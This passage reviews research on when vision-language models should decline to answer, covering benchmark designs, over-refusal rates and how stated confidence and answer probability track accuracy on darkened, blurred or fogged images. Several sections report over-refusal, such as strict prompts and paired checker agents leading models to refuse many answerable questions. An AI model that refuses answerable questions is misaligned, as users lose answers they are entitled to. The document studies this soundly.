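Their remedy, TIDE, adds the missing cases to training. After a preliminary stage that teaches the model to match questions with images, TIDE pairs each question with four pictures: the correct one, a black one, a wrong one from the same domain (another chest X-ray, say) and a wrong one from a different domain. The model should answer only when it has the correct picture. The table compares the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the average of four training runs, in per cent.

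| | Original | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages on black images | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Mirages on wrong images, same domain | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Mirages on wrong images, different domain | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Refusals with the correct image | 2.6 | 14.8 |

The last row shows over-refusal, the refusal of questions that the image can answer. It ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs and was highest in the runs with the fewest mirages. Prompting alone led to more over-refusal. On a separate development set, an instruction to abstain cut the original model's mirage rate to 7.0%, but the model then refused 38.0% of answerable questions. Human checks suggest that the automatic judge overstates mirage rates, so the absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons.

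When Ahmed and colleagues trained the model only on correct and black images, it stopped producing mirages on black images but still produced them on 92% of the wrong images. It had learned only to recognise a black frame, which ordinary software can do. A plausible wrong image, such as a frozen frame from a minute ago, is harder to catch because the picture itself looks normal.

### Photographs that lack the answer

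Research on unanswerable photographs often starts from VizWiz, a collection that Gurari and colleagues released in 2018. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) describes it as a set of real photographs and questions from blind users, with official labels for the questions that are unanswerable. The photographers could not check the focus or framing, so a picture of a medicine bottle might miss the label they were asking about. The flaws come from ordinary use, and the people asking wanted to know the answers.

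Later benchmarks mostly construct their unanswerable questions. MM-UPD, the benchmark presented in *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024), does this by removing the correct option, offering only irrelevant options, or pairing the question with an unrelated image. Each unsolvable question also has a solvable version. According to *Dr. No* (2026), the benchmark's "dual accuracy" gives credit only when a model answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one. A model that always or never abstains therefore scores zero. The measure penalises over-refusal, but a low score doesn't show whether a model refused too much or too little.

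*TUBench* (2024) uses hand-crafted unanswerable questions about code, geometry, tables and general pictures. *From Knowing to Abstaining*, by He and Chen (2026), reports F1 scores for identifying these questions of 52.2% for GPT-4o and 37.1% for GPT-4 Turbo. F1 combines missed refusals and over-refusals into one number, and both models are now old.

In both benchmarks, the model is told that a question may be unanswerable, and He and Chen found that some of the labels can be predicted from the question or the image alone. They trained small classifiers on features from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using only one of the two inputs. On the MM-UPD questions that test for a missing correct option, a classifier with only the text and options was right 99.8% of the time. On TUBench's table questions, a classifier with only the image was right 99.7% of the time, because the benchmark's makers had blanked out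 cells. A VLM that never trained on these labels may not use such cues, but a high score would not prove that it had compared the question with the picture.

### Declining with and without encouragement

He and Chen built the VAD-R benchmark to avoid these cues and measure abstention without a hint. It uses unedited photographs, and its test set has 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions. Qwen models wrote the questions and checked the unanswerable ones. A human reviewer then judged 93 of 100 sampled annotations fully correct.

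When the prompt contained only the image and the question, eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and three commercial models declined 16.3%. The open models declined 0% of the answerable questions, and the commercial models declined 2%. He and Chen then asked the models directly whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image. The open models rejected 78.0% of the unanswerable questions but also 22.8% of the answerable ones. The commercial models rejected 94.9% and 31.6%, respectively.

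When asked directly, the models could tell answerable from unanswerable questions far better than their ordinary answers suggested. For the commercial models, the difference between the rejection rates for the two kinds of question grew from about 14 to 63 percentage points. The direct question also made models more likely to say no, but that can't fully explain the result, because models saying no at random would have rejected both kinds equally often.

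He and Chen also found that a single direction in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of about 0.90, even when the prompt asked only for an answer. They conclude that the model represents answerability but doesn't act on it. *VisionTrap* (2025) similarly reports that models often identified a question as unanswerable in their written reasoning but then answered it confidently.

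However, the internal signal may be partly specific to VAD-R. Rep2Act, He and Chen's training method, uses this signal to make the model choose between answering and declining. It raised the 3B model's share of correct choices from 56.7% to 86.3% on VAD-R, but only from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench.

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested stronger encouragement to decline. Their benchmark, MM-AQA, has 553 exam questions in science, engineering and medicine and 1,526 questions about long documents. They made roughly half of the questions unanswerable by altering the question, image or document. The standard prompt allows a model to decline but doesn't press it to, while the strict prompt states consequences for wrong answers.

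The table shows the percentage of questions each model refused. The figures for answerable questions are calculated from the published abstention rates and are approximate.

| | Unanswerable, standard prompt | Answerable, standard prompt | Unanswerable, strict prompt | Answerable, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, exams | 1.2 | 0 | 41.7 | 5 |
| GPT-5, exams | 4.9 | 1 | 37.2 | 11 |
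| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, exams | 4.0 | 1 | 18.2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | 17.0 | 2 | 71.2 | 9 |
| GPT-5, documents | 2.0 | 1 | 53.5 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, documents | 3.6 | 1 | 37.9 | 7 |

The strict prompt increased correct refusals much more than over-refusals. On answerable exam questions, GPT-5's refusals rose by about ten points, but its correct answers fell by only 6.5 points, from 68.3% to 61.8%. Some of the extra refusals therefore probably replaced wrong answers, and may have been useful even though the questions were answerable.

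Adding a second copy of the model to check each answer increased refusals much more. With the strict prompt and step-by-step reasoning, a pair of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents refused 92.1% of the unanswerable exam questions. By the same calculation, they also refused about 52% of the answerable ones, and they correctly answered only 39.0% of all answerable questions. Using such a checker to decide when the model answers would stop most unsupported answers, but it would also block answers to about half of the answerable questions.

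### Absent and degraded evidence

Most of these questions ask for something the image does not contain. If a bottle's label is outside the frame, no model can read it. The correct response is the same for every model, so a benchmark can record one correct response for each question.

A degraded image may still contain some of the evidence, and models differ in how much of it they can use. *Lost in Contrast* uses VizWiz's official labels for when any model should abstain, but labels Food-101, a collection of dish photographs, separately for each model. On Food-101, a model should abstain if it doesn't rank the correct dish first and also fails in ten independent attempts. One model can therefore be expected to answer on a photograph where another should abstain.

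When an image still contains partial evidence, refusing to answer also discards useful information. A dark shape in fog might have a 70% chance of being a pedestrian, which is worth knowing even if it is too uncertain for a firm answer. Answering with lower confidence would preserve that information. A test of degraded images therefore needs to examine how a model's behaviour changes as evidence fades, for instance across levels of visibility, as well as whether it refuses when no evidence is left.

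MM-AQA includes both kinds of question. With the strict prompt and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 78.5% of exam questions that the researchers had rewritten to require unavailable information. It refused 43.3% when they had blurred, darkened or partly covered the image, and only 26.2% when they had masked or cropped away what the question needed. In the document set, it refused 86.4% of the questions whose evidence they had removed.

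Madhusudhan and colleagues argue that models decline to answer when something is obviously missing, such as a page, but try to recover an answer when the input looks mostly intact. That fits the low rate of declining on cropped images, where the answer is also absent but the rest of the picture still looks usable. The difference between cropping and blur is only about two standard errors, based on groups of 80 and 60 questions, so their order could be partly due to chance.

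Training on missing evidence may partly carry over to degraded images. Ahmed and colleagues trained with black images and wrong images, but no blurred ones. When they blurred the correct images, the refusal rate of one trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 29.2% to 63.0%. The rise alone does not show that the model refused the right questions, because a blur that hides the answer to one question can leave the answer to another visible.

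## Stated confidence and answer probability on degraded photographs

Unlike a refusal, a confidence score can fall gradually as an image gets worse. To be useful, the score has to fall when the model's accuracy falls, and fall most for wrong answers. The confidence that models state in words has mostly failed to do either. The probability they assign to their answers has done much better in some tests, though it is less reliable than the best-known results suggest.

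### Three commercial models under noise, blur and compression

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus questions about photographs and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100%. The photographs came in an original version and 15 corrupted ones, made with Gaussian noise (random speckle), defocus blur or JPEG compression, each at five severities. Newer models have since replaced all three.

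The questions were open-ended, so the researchers checked every answer by hand, which kept the question sets small. They used 36 easy questions, 29 deliberately hard ones and 13 counting tasks, which gave just over 3,700 answers.

On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the corruption got worse, and confidence stayed fairly stable. Average confidence was higher than accuracy for every model, corruption and severity. On the hard questions, the gap was wider and grew more steadily. A straight line relating expected calibration error (ECE) to severity explained 68% to 95% of the variation for the nine pairs of model and corruption. On the easy questions, it explained between 11% and 93%, and only Claude and Gemini under noise were above 60%. These percentages measure how closely six points follow a line, not how steep the line is. Each point is based on 29 or 36 questions, so one answer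 changes accuracy by about three percentage points.

Confidence did sometimes fall as photographs became more degraded. When asked where a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto was taken, Claude named the bridge with 90% confidence. As the blur increased, it answered only "Kyoto, Japan", which was still correct, with confidence falling from 80% to 75% and then 70%. At the fourth blur severity, it wrongly answered Lake Como in Italy, and its confidence rose to 75%.

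In the counting tasks, the model had to give a range that it was 95% sure contained the true number. In most conditions, even on clean images, the true number fell within that range less than 25% of the time. The model's single best guess was often reasonably close, but the range around it was far too narrow.

Borszukovszki and colleagues also found that more refusal went with better calibration. GPT-4 Vision refused much more often than the other two models on blurred images and hard questions, and it had the lowest calibration error. Part of this follows from the scoring, which left refusals out of the ECE. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right. Its ECE is 0.30. If it declines two of the questions it would have got wrong, six of the remaining eight are right and the ECE falls to 0.15, although the model still states 90% every time. If it declines two that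 it would have got right, the ECE rises to 0.40. So refusal improves calibration only when it removes mostly wrong answers. Declining those questions is useful, but it is a different ability from stating a sensible confidence level.

Refusals can't fully explain GPT-4 Vision's lead in calibration. On the easy questions with noisy images, the three models refused at similar rates but still differed in expected calibration error. With JPEG compression, the models rarely refused, and GPT-4 Vision was again somewhat better calibrated.

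In one of its sequences, GPT-4 Vision gave confident wrong answers at three severities of noise before it declined to answer. The question was what a sheep had on it, and the correct answer was an ear tag. The model got this right on the clean image and at the first severity. At the second and third, it answered that there was nothing unusual, with 95% and 100% confidence, and at the fourth it described a blue blanket, with 90% confidence. At the fifth, it remarked on the noise and declined to answer.

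Evidence from newer models is less direct. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) had four models label their confidence as low, medium or high, first with clean inputs and then with corrupted text, images and audio together. The share of wrong answers labelled "high" rose from 17% to 32%, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 5.8 to 10.5 percentage points. The direction is the same as in the older study, but because all three inputs were corrupted, the result can't be attributed to the images alone.

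### Two signals from the same answer

Ferdous compared stated confidence with answer probability for the same answers from two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, each with about 2 billion parameters.

The test used 100 photographs of dishes from Food-101, each with four possible names. Ferdous degraded them in six ways meant to resemble faults of phone photography, at three severities each:

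| Degradation | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light: brightness multiplied by, with noise added | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Glare: brightness multiplied by | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| JPEG compression: quality setting | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| Motion blur: kernel radius | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Rotation | 5° | 12° | 20° |
| Resampling: shrunk to this fraction, then enlarged | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

With the clean originals this makes 19 conditions, and 3,800 answers from the two models. As a formula, the average token probability that Ferdous uses is:

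c = (1/T) × Σ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, yₜ is the token at position t, x is the input image and question, and the sum runs over all T positions. Each term is the probability the model gave to the token it produced, given everything before it.

Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Ferdous tried three prompts on five photographs each with SmolVLM, and only one of the 15 replies contained a usable confidence score, so the SmolVLM results cover only answer probability.

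The prompt may be partly responsible for Qwen's nearly constant stated confidence. It included a worked example with the answer "pizza" and a confidence of 85, and a small model may stay close to the number it has just seen. Ferdous acknowledges this possibility and says that other prompts need testing. The two alternatives tried in the pilot produced no usable replies, since one yielded only numbers and the other only answers.

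Work on a newer model suggests the problem isn't limited to one prompt. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-VL-4B on mathematical questions with images. The model writes out its reasoning, answers, and then gives a confidence from 0 to 10. When the researchers blocked the model's access to all of that preceding text, its stated confidence went up. They also measured confidence just before and just after phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", and in 78.5% of cases it moved by no more than 0.02. These results suggest that the stated number depends only weakly on how the model reached its answer, but they don't test corruption awareness because the images were not degraded.

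### How many errors stand behind the scores

Ferdous's main finding is that Qwen2-VL-2B's answer probability separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, while the AUROC for its stated confidence is typically near 0.50, or chance. The 0.92 to 0.99 range excludes severe low light, which Ferdous treats as a separate failure, and the two milder levels of glare, where answer probability had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.85.

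A larger difficulty is that the model rarely made mistakes. On clean photographs it was right 99% of the time and made only one mistake, so the AUROC of 0.92 means that this mistake received a lower probability than about 92% of the correct answers. A different mistake might have given a very different AUROC.

The published intervals don't capture this uncertainty. Ferdous calculated them by bootstrapping: drawing answers at random from the original set, allowing the same answer to be drawn more than once, and recomputing the score each time. If the original set contains only one mistake, any mistakes in a redrawn set are copies of it. The interval for clean images, 0.86 to 0.97, therefore reflects only variation among the correct answers.

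Ferdous singles out four conditions in which the intervals for the two signals don't overlap, and calls the difference statistically robust. Each of these conditions has an accuracy of 99%, which means one error. Conditions with more errors give better evidence, so the table lists every condition with at least seven, along with clean images for comparison. The error counts are calculated from the published accuracies, and 95% intervals are in brackets.

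| Qwen2-VL-2B | Wrong answers in 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 (0.47–0.51) | 0.92 (0.86–0.97) |
| Moderate glare | 7 | 0.64 (0.49–0.83) | 0.85 (0.72–0.96) |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 (0.50–0.75) | 0.96 (0.90–1.00) |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 (0.43–0.79) | 0.92 (0.83–0.99) |
| Severe resampling | 8 | 0.50 (0.30–0.70) | 0.95 (0.88–1.00) |
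| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 (0.55–0.83) | 0.91 (0.80–0.98) |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 (0.54–0.80) | 0.62 (0.48–0.75) |

Excluding severe low light, answer probability scores between 0.85 and 0.96 on these conditions, and stated confidence scores between 0.50 and 0.69. The intervals don't overlap for motion blur, moderate low light and resampling. Answer probability therefore still has an advantage, at a slightly lower level than in the headline result. The conditions are not independent, though, because they all use the same 100 photographs, and the model may well mistake the same dish under both blur and glare.

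SmolVLM made more mistakes, and its answer probability was much less useful. With severe glare, the model got 26 answers wrong and its answer probability scored 0.67 (interval 0.55 to 0.78). The score was 0.77 with moderate glare (13 wrong) and 0.75 with severe compression (11 wrong). A gate based on this signal would catch some errors but also withhold many correct answers.

### Severe low light, and a repair that made things worse

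At 15% of the original brightness, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its stated confidence was still 0.87. Its answer probability fell by only 0.057, about twice as much as its stated confidence, while accuracy fell by 0.77. Answer probability also no longer ranked correct answers above wrong ones reliably. Its AUROC was 0.62, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.75 that includes chance (0.5). SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, with an AUROC of 0.54.

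This is also the only condition with many errors, and here stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.68, did at least as well as answer probability. Average stated confidence hardly changes, but the small variations around that average apparently helped a little in telling right answers from wrong ones. The two intervals overlap widely, so the reversal may be chance. Still, the claim that stated confidence is useless rests mostly on conditions with few errors to detect.

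Borszukovszki and colleagues had suggested that temperature scaling might correct overconfidence, and Ferdous tried it on Qwen's stated confidence. In severe low light, the scaling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.650 to 0.756.

Temperature scaling widens the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in severe low light because Ferdous fitted the temperature on clean photographs, where the model was right 99% of the time but stated about 90% confidence. The best temperature for those images was 0.50, which raises confidence because it is below 1. For a single probability, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds. A stated 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 81 to 1, or 0.988. This almost exactly matches the accuracy on clean images, where the ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, the same rule turns 0.87 into about 0.98, but only 22% of the answers are right,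 so the gap grows from 0.65 to about 0.76.

Ferdous attributes the failure to the signal being nearly constant, but that explains only why rescaling couldn't make the signal better at identifying errors. The ECE rose because the correction learned from clean images shifted the signal in the wrong direction for dark ones. The same happened to a lesser degree with severe glare, severe motion blur, severe resampling and moderate low light.

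### Larger models and coarser weights

A 2-billion-parameter model may be too small to judge from. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2-VL on the same kind of test, with 5,700 answers in all: the 2B model with 16-bit weights, the same model quantized to 4 bits (each weight is rounded to one of 16 values to save memory), and the 7B model at 4 bits. All three fit on a 16-gigabyte graphics card. The figures are averages over the 19 conditions.

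| | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies with a usable stated confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, answer probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The larger model always gave a numerical confidence, but this was still a poor guide to whether its answer was correct. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.60 or less in eight of the 19 conditions, including every level of low light. The AUROC of answer probability was at least 0.90 in 18 of the 19. These averages have the same weakness as before, because they count a condition with one error as much as a condition with 20.

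Quantizing the 2B model reduced accuracy only slightly but lowered the AUROC of answer probability from 0.95 to 0.80. Ferdous concludes that rounding the weights damages the confidence signal. Some of the drop may instead come from the format of the replies, because the quantized model often ignored the requested layout and wrote only the name of the dish. In such a reply, the first token of the name is an alternative to the word "Answer", which the prompt asked for, so its probability reflects the choice of layout as well as the choice of dish. Mixing the two kinds of reply would make the ranking by probability less reliable even if the model's judgement of the pictures were unchanged.

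The more practical test for a gate is whether a threshold chosen on clean images still works on degraded ones. Ferdous set the threshold on answer probability so that each model answered 90% of the clean photographs, then kept it unchanged for the degraded ones.

| | Share answered | Wrong answers let through, as a share of all photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, 4-bit: clean | 90% | 2% |
| 2B, 4-bit: severe low light | 48% | 6% |
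| 2B, 4-bit: severe glare | 65% | 12% |
| 7B, 4-bit: clean | 90% | 0% |
| 7B, 4-bit: severe low light | 39% | 0% |
| 7B, 4-bit: severe glare | 44% | 0% |

In severe low light, the 7B model was wrong on 20 of the 100 photographs. Its threshold withheld all 20 wrong answers, but also 41 correct ones. Ferdous writes that the larger model's threshold "can be trusted after calibration", but these results don't support so strong a claim. The 39 answers it let through were all correct, but with so few answers the true error rate could still be about 7%. The degraded images were also versions of the photographs used to set the threshold, and new photographs would be a harder test.

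The follow-up also casts doubt on the most striking number in the first study, the 16-bit 2B model's 22% accuracy in severe low light. With the same model, source of photographs and low-light settings, the follow-up reports 60%, and neither paper explains the difference. The gap of 38 answers is too large to result only from the follow-up's decision to give credit for replies that consisted of just the dish's name, because the model left out its confidence in only about 1% of its 1,900 replies, fewer than 30. More generous marking also can't explain why the model's average accuracy in the other 18 conditions was about four points lower than before. Something else must have differed, perhaps the wrong options offered with each photograph. Severe darkness did the most damage in both studies, but it is uncertain how close it brings a small model to guessing.

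### When wrong answers get high probabilities

Answer probability can be much less well calibrated on tasks harder than choosing one of four dishes. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, gave a 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL-7B 2,000 open questions about clean photographs from VQAv2, a standard question-answering collection. The average answer probability was 0.999, but 55.6% of the answers were right. All 2,000 answers fell into the top confidence bin, so the ECE was 0.443.

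Erol computed the geometric mean of the token probabilities and Ferdous used the ordinary mean, but the choice makes almost no difference with values this close to 1. Erol concludes that the signal has no value for a gate, which doesn't quite follow from the published numbers. A model could give its right answers 0.9999 and its wrong ones 0.998, and all of them would land in the top bin while still being ranked perfectly. Erol doesn't report an AUROC, which would settle the question. In practice, a threshold that depends on the third decimal place would be fragile. Erol also blurred 100 photographs but measured only accuracy on them, so it isn't known whether confidence this high would fall on a degraded image.

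In a much larger study, *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models' answer probabilities on clean images with those on corrupted versions. They tested 13 open models on 849 multiple-choice questions, with 19 corruptions at five severities. The benchmark, Bench-C, yields more than a million of these comparisons.

The researchers selected questions that are sensitive to corruption. Starting from 4,000 questions, they ran three small models on corrupted versions of the photographs and kept questions whose answers changed as the severity increased, favoring a variety of subjects. The rates would therefore be lower in ordinary use.

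The models answered about 52% of these questions correctly on clean images. Corruption turned 23% of those correct answers into wrong ones and 10% of the wrong answers into correct ones, for a net drop in accuracy of about seven points.

Sui and colleagues measure how well confidence fits each answer by the distance between the probability of the chosen option and the ideal value, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 0.6 has a gap of 0.4, and a wrong answer at 0.8 has a gap of 0.8. They combine the change in this gap, ΔC, with the change in entropy, ΔS, which is negative when the model concentrates its probability on fewer options. The result is the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS):

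RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊[−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊[−ΔC]₊

The notation [z]₊ means z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The second term lowers the score when the gap between confidence and correctness grows while entropy falls, and the third lowers it when the gap shrinks while entropy rises. For example, if a question has four options and corruption changes a right answer with probability 0.6 into a wrong one with probability 0.8, with the remaining probability spread evenly, the gap grows by 0.4 and the entropy falls by 0.28. The score is then −0.4 − 0.4 × 0.28, or about −0.51.

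All 13 models had negative average scores, from −0.049 for mPLUG-Owl3 to −0.118 for Qwen2.5-VL. The ranking is easy to misread because the score measures change, and a model that starts with more correct answers can lose more of them. Qwen2.5-VL ranked last although it was the most accurate model on the corrupted images, at 55%. Emu3-Chat had the second-best score but only 31% accuracy on those images.

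The averages behind the score are more useful for judging a gate. When corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the gap grew by 0.679 on average. For each such pair, the growth equals the confidence in the right answer plus the confidence in the wrong one, minus 1, so the two confidences add up to about 1.68 on average. Since neither can exceed 1, the wrong answers had an average confidence of at least 0.68. A gate for corrupted images should catch these errors, but many of them would pass a moderate threshold.

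Confidence fell by less than 0.01 on average for answers that were wrong both before and after corruption, and by about 0.02 for answers that stayed right. In 22.6% of all comparisons, confidence fitted the answer less well while the model became more decisive. Sui and colleagues don't report an AUROC, so their results can't be compared directly with Ferdous's. They do show that, on harder and more varied questions, answer probability doesn't reliably drop when an image gets worse.

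They also describe a way to estimate these probabilities for commercial models that return only text, which is to ask the same question many times with random sampling switched on and count how often each option comes back. On 100 questions put to Qwen3-VL-Plus, this gave an average RAS of −0.036, compared with −0.037 from the real probabilities. The method needs many calls for each answer, which would make it hard to use in a system that has to respond quickly.

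### A check in front of the model

Ferdous recommends using answer probability rather than stated confidence to decide when to defer, except in severe low light, where neither signal is safe enough. A system that may receive such dark photographs should have a separate image-quality check before they reach the model. Ferdous did not build one in either study, but a basic version is simple because ordinary software can measure how dark a photograph is without identifying anything in it.

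The benefit of a brightness check depends on the model. Rejecting every severely darkened photograph in the first study would have stopped 78 wrong answers from Qwen2-VL-2B, but also 22 right ones. With the 7B model in the follow-up, the same rule would have stopped 20 wrong answers and 80 right ones. The threshold on answer probability already accepted 39 of those right answers without letting any wrong ones through. The limit on darkness therefore has to be set for each model, and loosened as models get better at using what is left in the image. A brightness check would also not catch the errors Erol found, because the model made those with near-total confidence on uncorrupted photographs.

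## Fog and murky water measured in metres

Most studies grade fog from 1 to 5, so an engineer cannot set a limit on it as easily as on darkness. Fauzan and Surya instead grade fog by visibility, the distance in metres at which a black object has almost vanished. They showed five small open models photographs with steadily thicker fog to find the visibility at which the models start making mistakes and the visibility at which they first show any sign of doing so.

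The accuracy of all five models fell from near its level on clean images to chance over a narrow range of visibility, while four of them stayed confident. Those four usually declined to answer when one of the options was that the image was too unclear. One of them declined much less often when that option was worded "I don't know", and all four almost always answered yes-or-no questions.

### Fog of a known thickness

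Fog removes part of the light travelling from an object to the camera and adds whitish light of its own. For each pixel, the study computes

I = J t + B(1 − t), with t = exp(−3.912 z/V)

Here J is the pixel's brightness in the clear photograph and I is its brightness in fog. B is the brightness of the fog itself, which the study sets to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance to the object is z and the visibility is V, both in metres. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The constant 3.912 is the natural logarithm of 50, so one fiftieth (2%) of the light from an object at the visibility distance reaches the camera.

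The typical depth of the study's scenes is 13.8 m. About 42% of the light from an object at that distance arrives when visibility is 62.5 m, 3% when it is 15.6 m, and 0.1% when it is 7.8 m. The finished pictures have 256 brightness levels per colour. By the formula, a black object and a white one at 13.8 m differ by about 60 levels when visibility is 62.5 m and about four when it is 15.6 m. When it is 7.8 m, they differ by a fraction of one level, which rounding removes, so no model could tell them apart. More light arrives from nearer objects, with about 8% still arriving from 5 m away when visibility is 7.8 m.

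The underwater version uses the absorption of pure water, which weakens red light about 28 times as strongly as blue. Fauzan and Surya multiply the absorption at all wavelengths by the same factor to make the water less clear, and they state visibility for blue, the colour that travels furthest. By their figures, blue visibility in pure water is about 400 m, so they need a factor of about 200 to reduce it to 1.95 m. The pictures turn blue and lose their distant objects, but they don't look like muddy water because the simulation leaves out the light-scattering particles that cause much of the murkiness in real water.

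The 1,000 photographs come from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and each contains a vehicle or an outdoor object. Depth Anything V2, a neural network, used the clear photographs to estimate distances in each scene. Visibility has eight levels, halving each time from 250 m down to 1.95 m. In the main task, a red box marks one object and the model chooses the object's name from four options. The box is added after the fog, so it stays visible.

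In a pilot with 200 images, models scored 11% to 16% on blank pictures, below the 25% expected from guessing, because some categories appeared more often as wrong options than as right ones. The main study balanced the options, and models then scored 24% to 30% on a plain grey image.

### Where accuracy falls and confidence does not

The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, across the fog levels. The last two columns come from separate prompts that added a fifth option, either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know".

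| Visibility | Accuracy | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 99% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 8% | 1% |
| 31.3 m | 92% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 85% | 53% |
| 3.9 m | 25% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 94% | 66% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 93% | 64% |
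| Plain grey image | 26% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 85% | 45% |

At 3.9 m the model is guessing, but its average answer probability is still 0.80 and its stated confidence is 0.90. Fauzan and Surya summarise such gaps with the blind-spot width:

W = log₁₀(V_acc / V_aware)

V_acc is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its clean value to chance. This model's accuracy reaches that halfway point, 62%, at 12.4 m. V_aware is the visibility at which a sign of awareness, such as answer probability, has moved halfway. W is 0 when V_aware equals V_acc and 1 when V_aware is a tenth of V_acc.

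The model's answer probability never reaches its halfway point of about 0.63. The calculation therefore uses the last visibility tested, 1.95 m, which gives a lower bound of log₁₀(12.4/1.95) = 0.80. The other three confident models have lower bounds between 0.79 and 0.86. Fauzan and Surya describe this as confidence lagging accuracy by a factor of at least 6.2 in visibility.

That factor depends mostly on where the test stopped. Qwen3-VL-2B's answer probability is still 0.82 on a plain grey image, which is equivalent to infinitely thick fog, so testing thicker fog would have raised the bound without ever bringing confidence down to 0.63. For these models, "confidence never falls half-way to chance" is more accurate than "confidence falls late".

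In the published averages, answer probability begins to fall in about the same fog as accuracy. The model's answer probability ranges from 1.00 on clean images to 0.82 on grey ones. It reaches the half-way point, 0.91, at 15.6 m, slightly before accuracy reaches its own half-way point. The same calculation for the other three confident models gives roughly 14 to 17 m, against 12 to 14 m for accuracy. Answer probability therefore falls in time, but too little to cross a threshold that an engineer chose on clear images.

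Such a threshold would accept many wrong answers. In fog and murky water with visibility of 15.6 m or less, about half of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers had a probability of 0.9 or more, but only 45% of those were right. The corresponding accuracies for InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B were 50% and 46%.

Within a single level of fog, answer probability separated right answers from wrong ones well as long as something was visible. Qwen3-VL-2B's error-detection AUROC was 0.98 at 62.5 m, 0.89 at 15.6 m and 0.53 at 1.95 m. The 0.98 is based on about 30 errors, whereas some of the scores in Ferdous's tests are based on only one. The AUROC is near chance at 1.95 m because when the image holds no information, right answers are lucky guesses, and no signal could distinguish them from unlucky ones. A gate would need a low probability for every answer at that distance, but this model's average is 0.81.

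Stated confidence was even less responsive, and telling the model to give a low number if the image was too unclear didn't help. When Fauzan and Surya tried this on 300 of the images, Qwen3-VL-2B's average confidence at 1.95 m was 0.96, higher than the 0.90 it gave without the instruction.

SmolVLM2-2.2B was the exception among the five. Its answer probability fell with its accuracy, from 0.70 on clean images to 0.38 in the thickest fog, for a W of 0.07. But it was right on 85% of the clean images, so a threshold high enough to withhold its guesses in fog would also withhold many correct answers on clean images. It never stated a usable confidence.

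### The wording of the way out

The option to decline did much better than either kind of confidence. For the four confident models, the share of questions on which they chose "too unclear" reached its half-way point slightly before accuracy did, with W between −0.21 and −0.06 in fog. The next table gives the percentage of questions each model declined.

| | Clean, "too unclear" | 7.8 m fog, "too unclear" | 7.8 m fog, "I don't know" | 7.8 m fog, yes/no question, "too unclear" |
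|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1 | 85 | 53 | 1 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 2 | 97 | 85 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 4 | 92 | 91 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3 | 95 | 88 | 9 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 96 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

Wording made a large difference to Qwen3-VL-2B and almost none to Gemma. The gap was wider under water, where at 7.8 m Qwen3-VL-2B chose the first wording on 70% of questions and the second on 30%. SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" on 96% of clear photographs and "I don't know" on 48% of them. If tested only in fog, it would have appeared to decline every time it should.

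The better models also lost some correct answers by declining. At 15.6 m, Qwen3-VL-4B was wrong on 26% of the questions when it had to choose an object, but it declined 64% when it could. Even if it declined every question it had got wrong, it gave up correct answers on at least 38% of the questions. The minimum for Qwen3-VL-2B was 18%. Some of those correct answers would have been guesses, as in DriveBench, so the loss is smaller than it looks.

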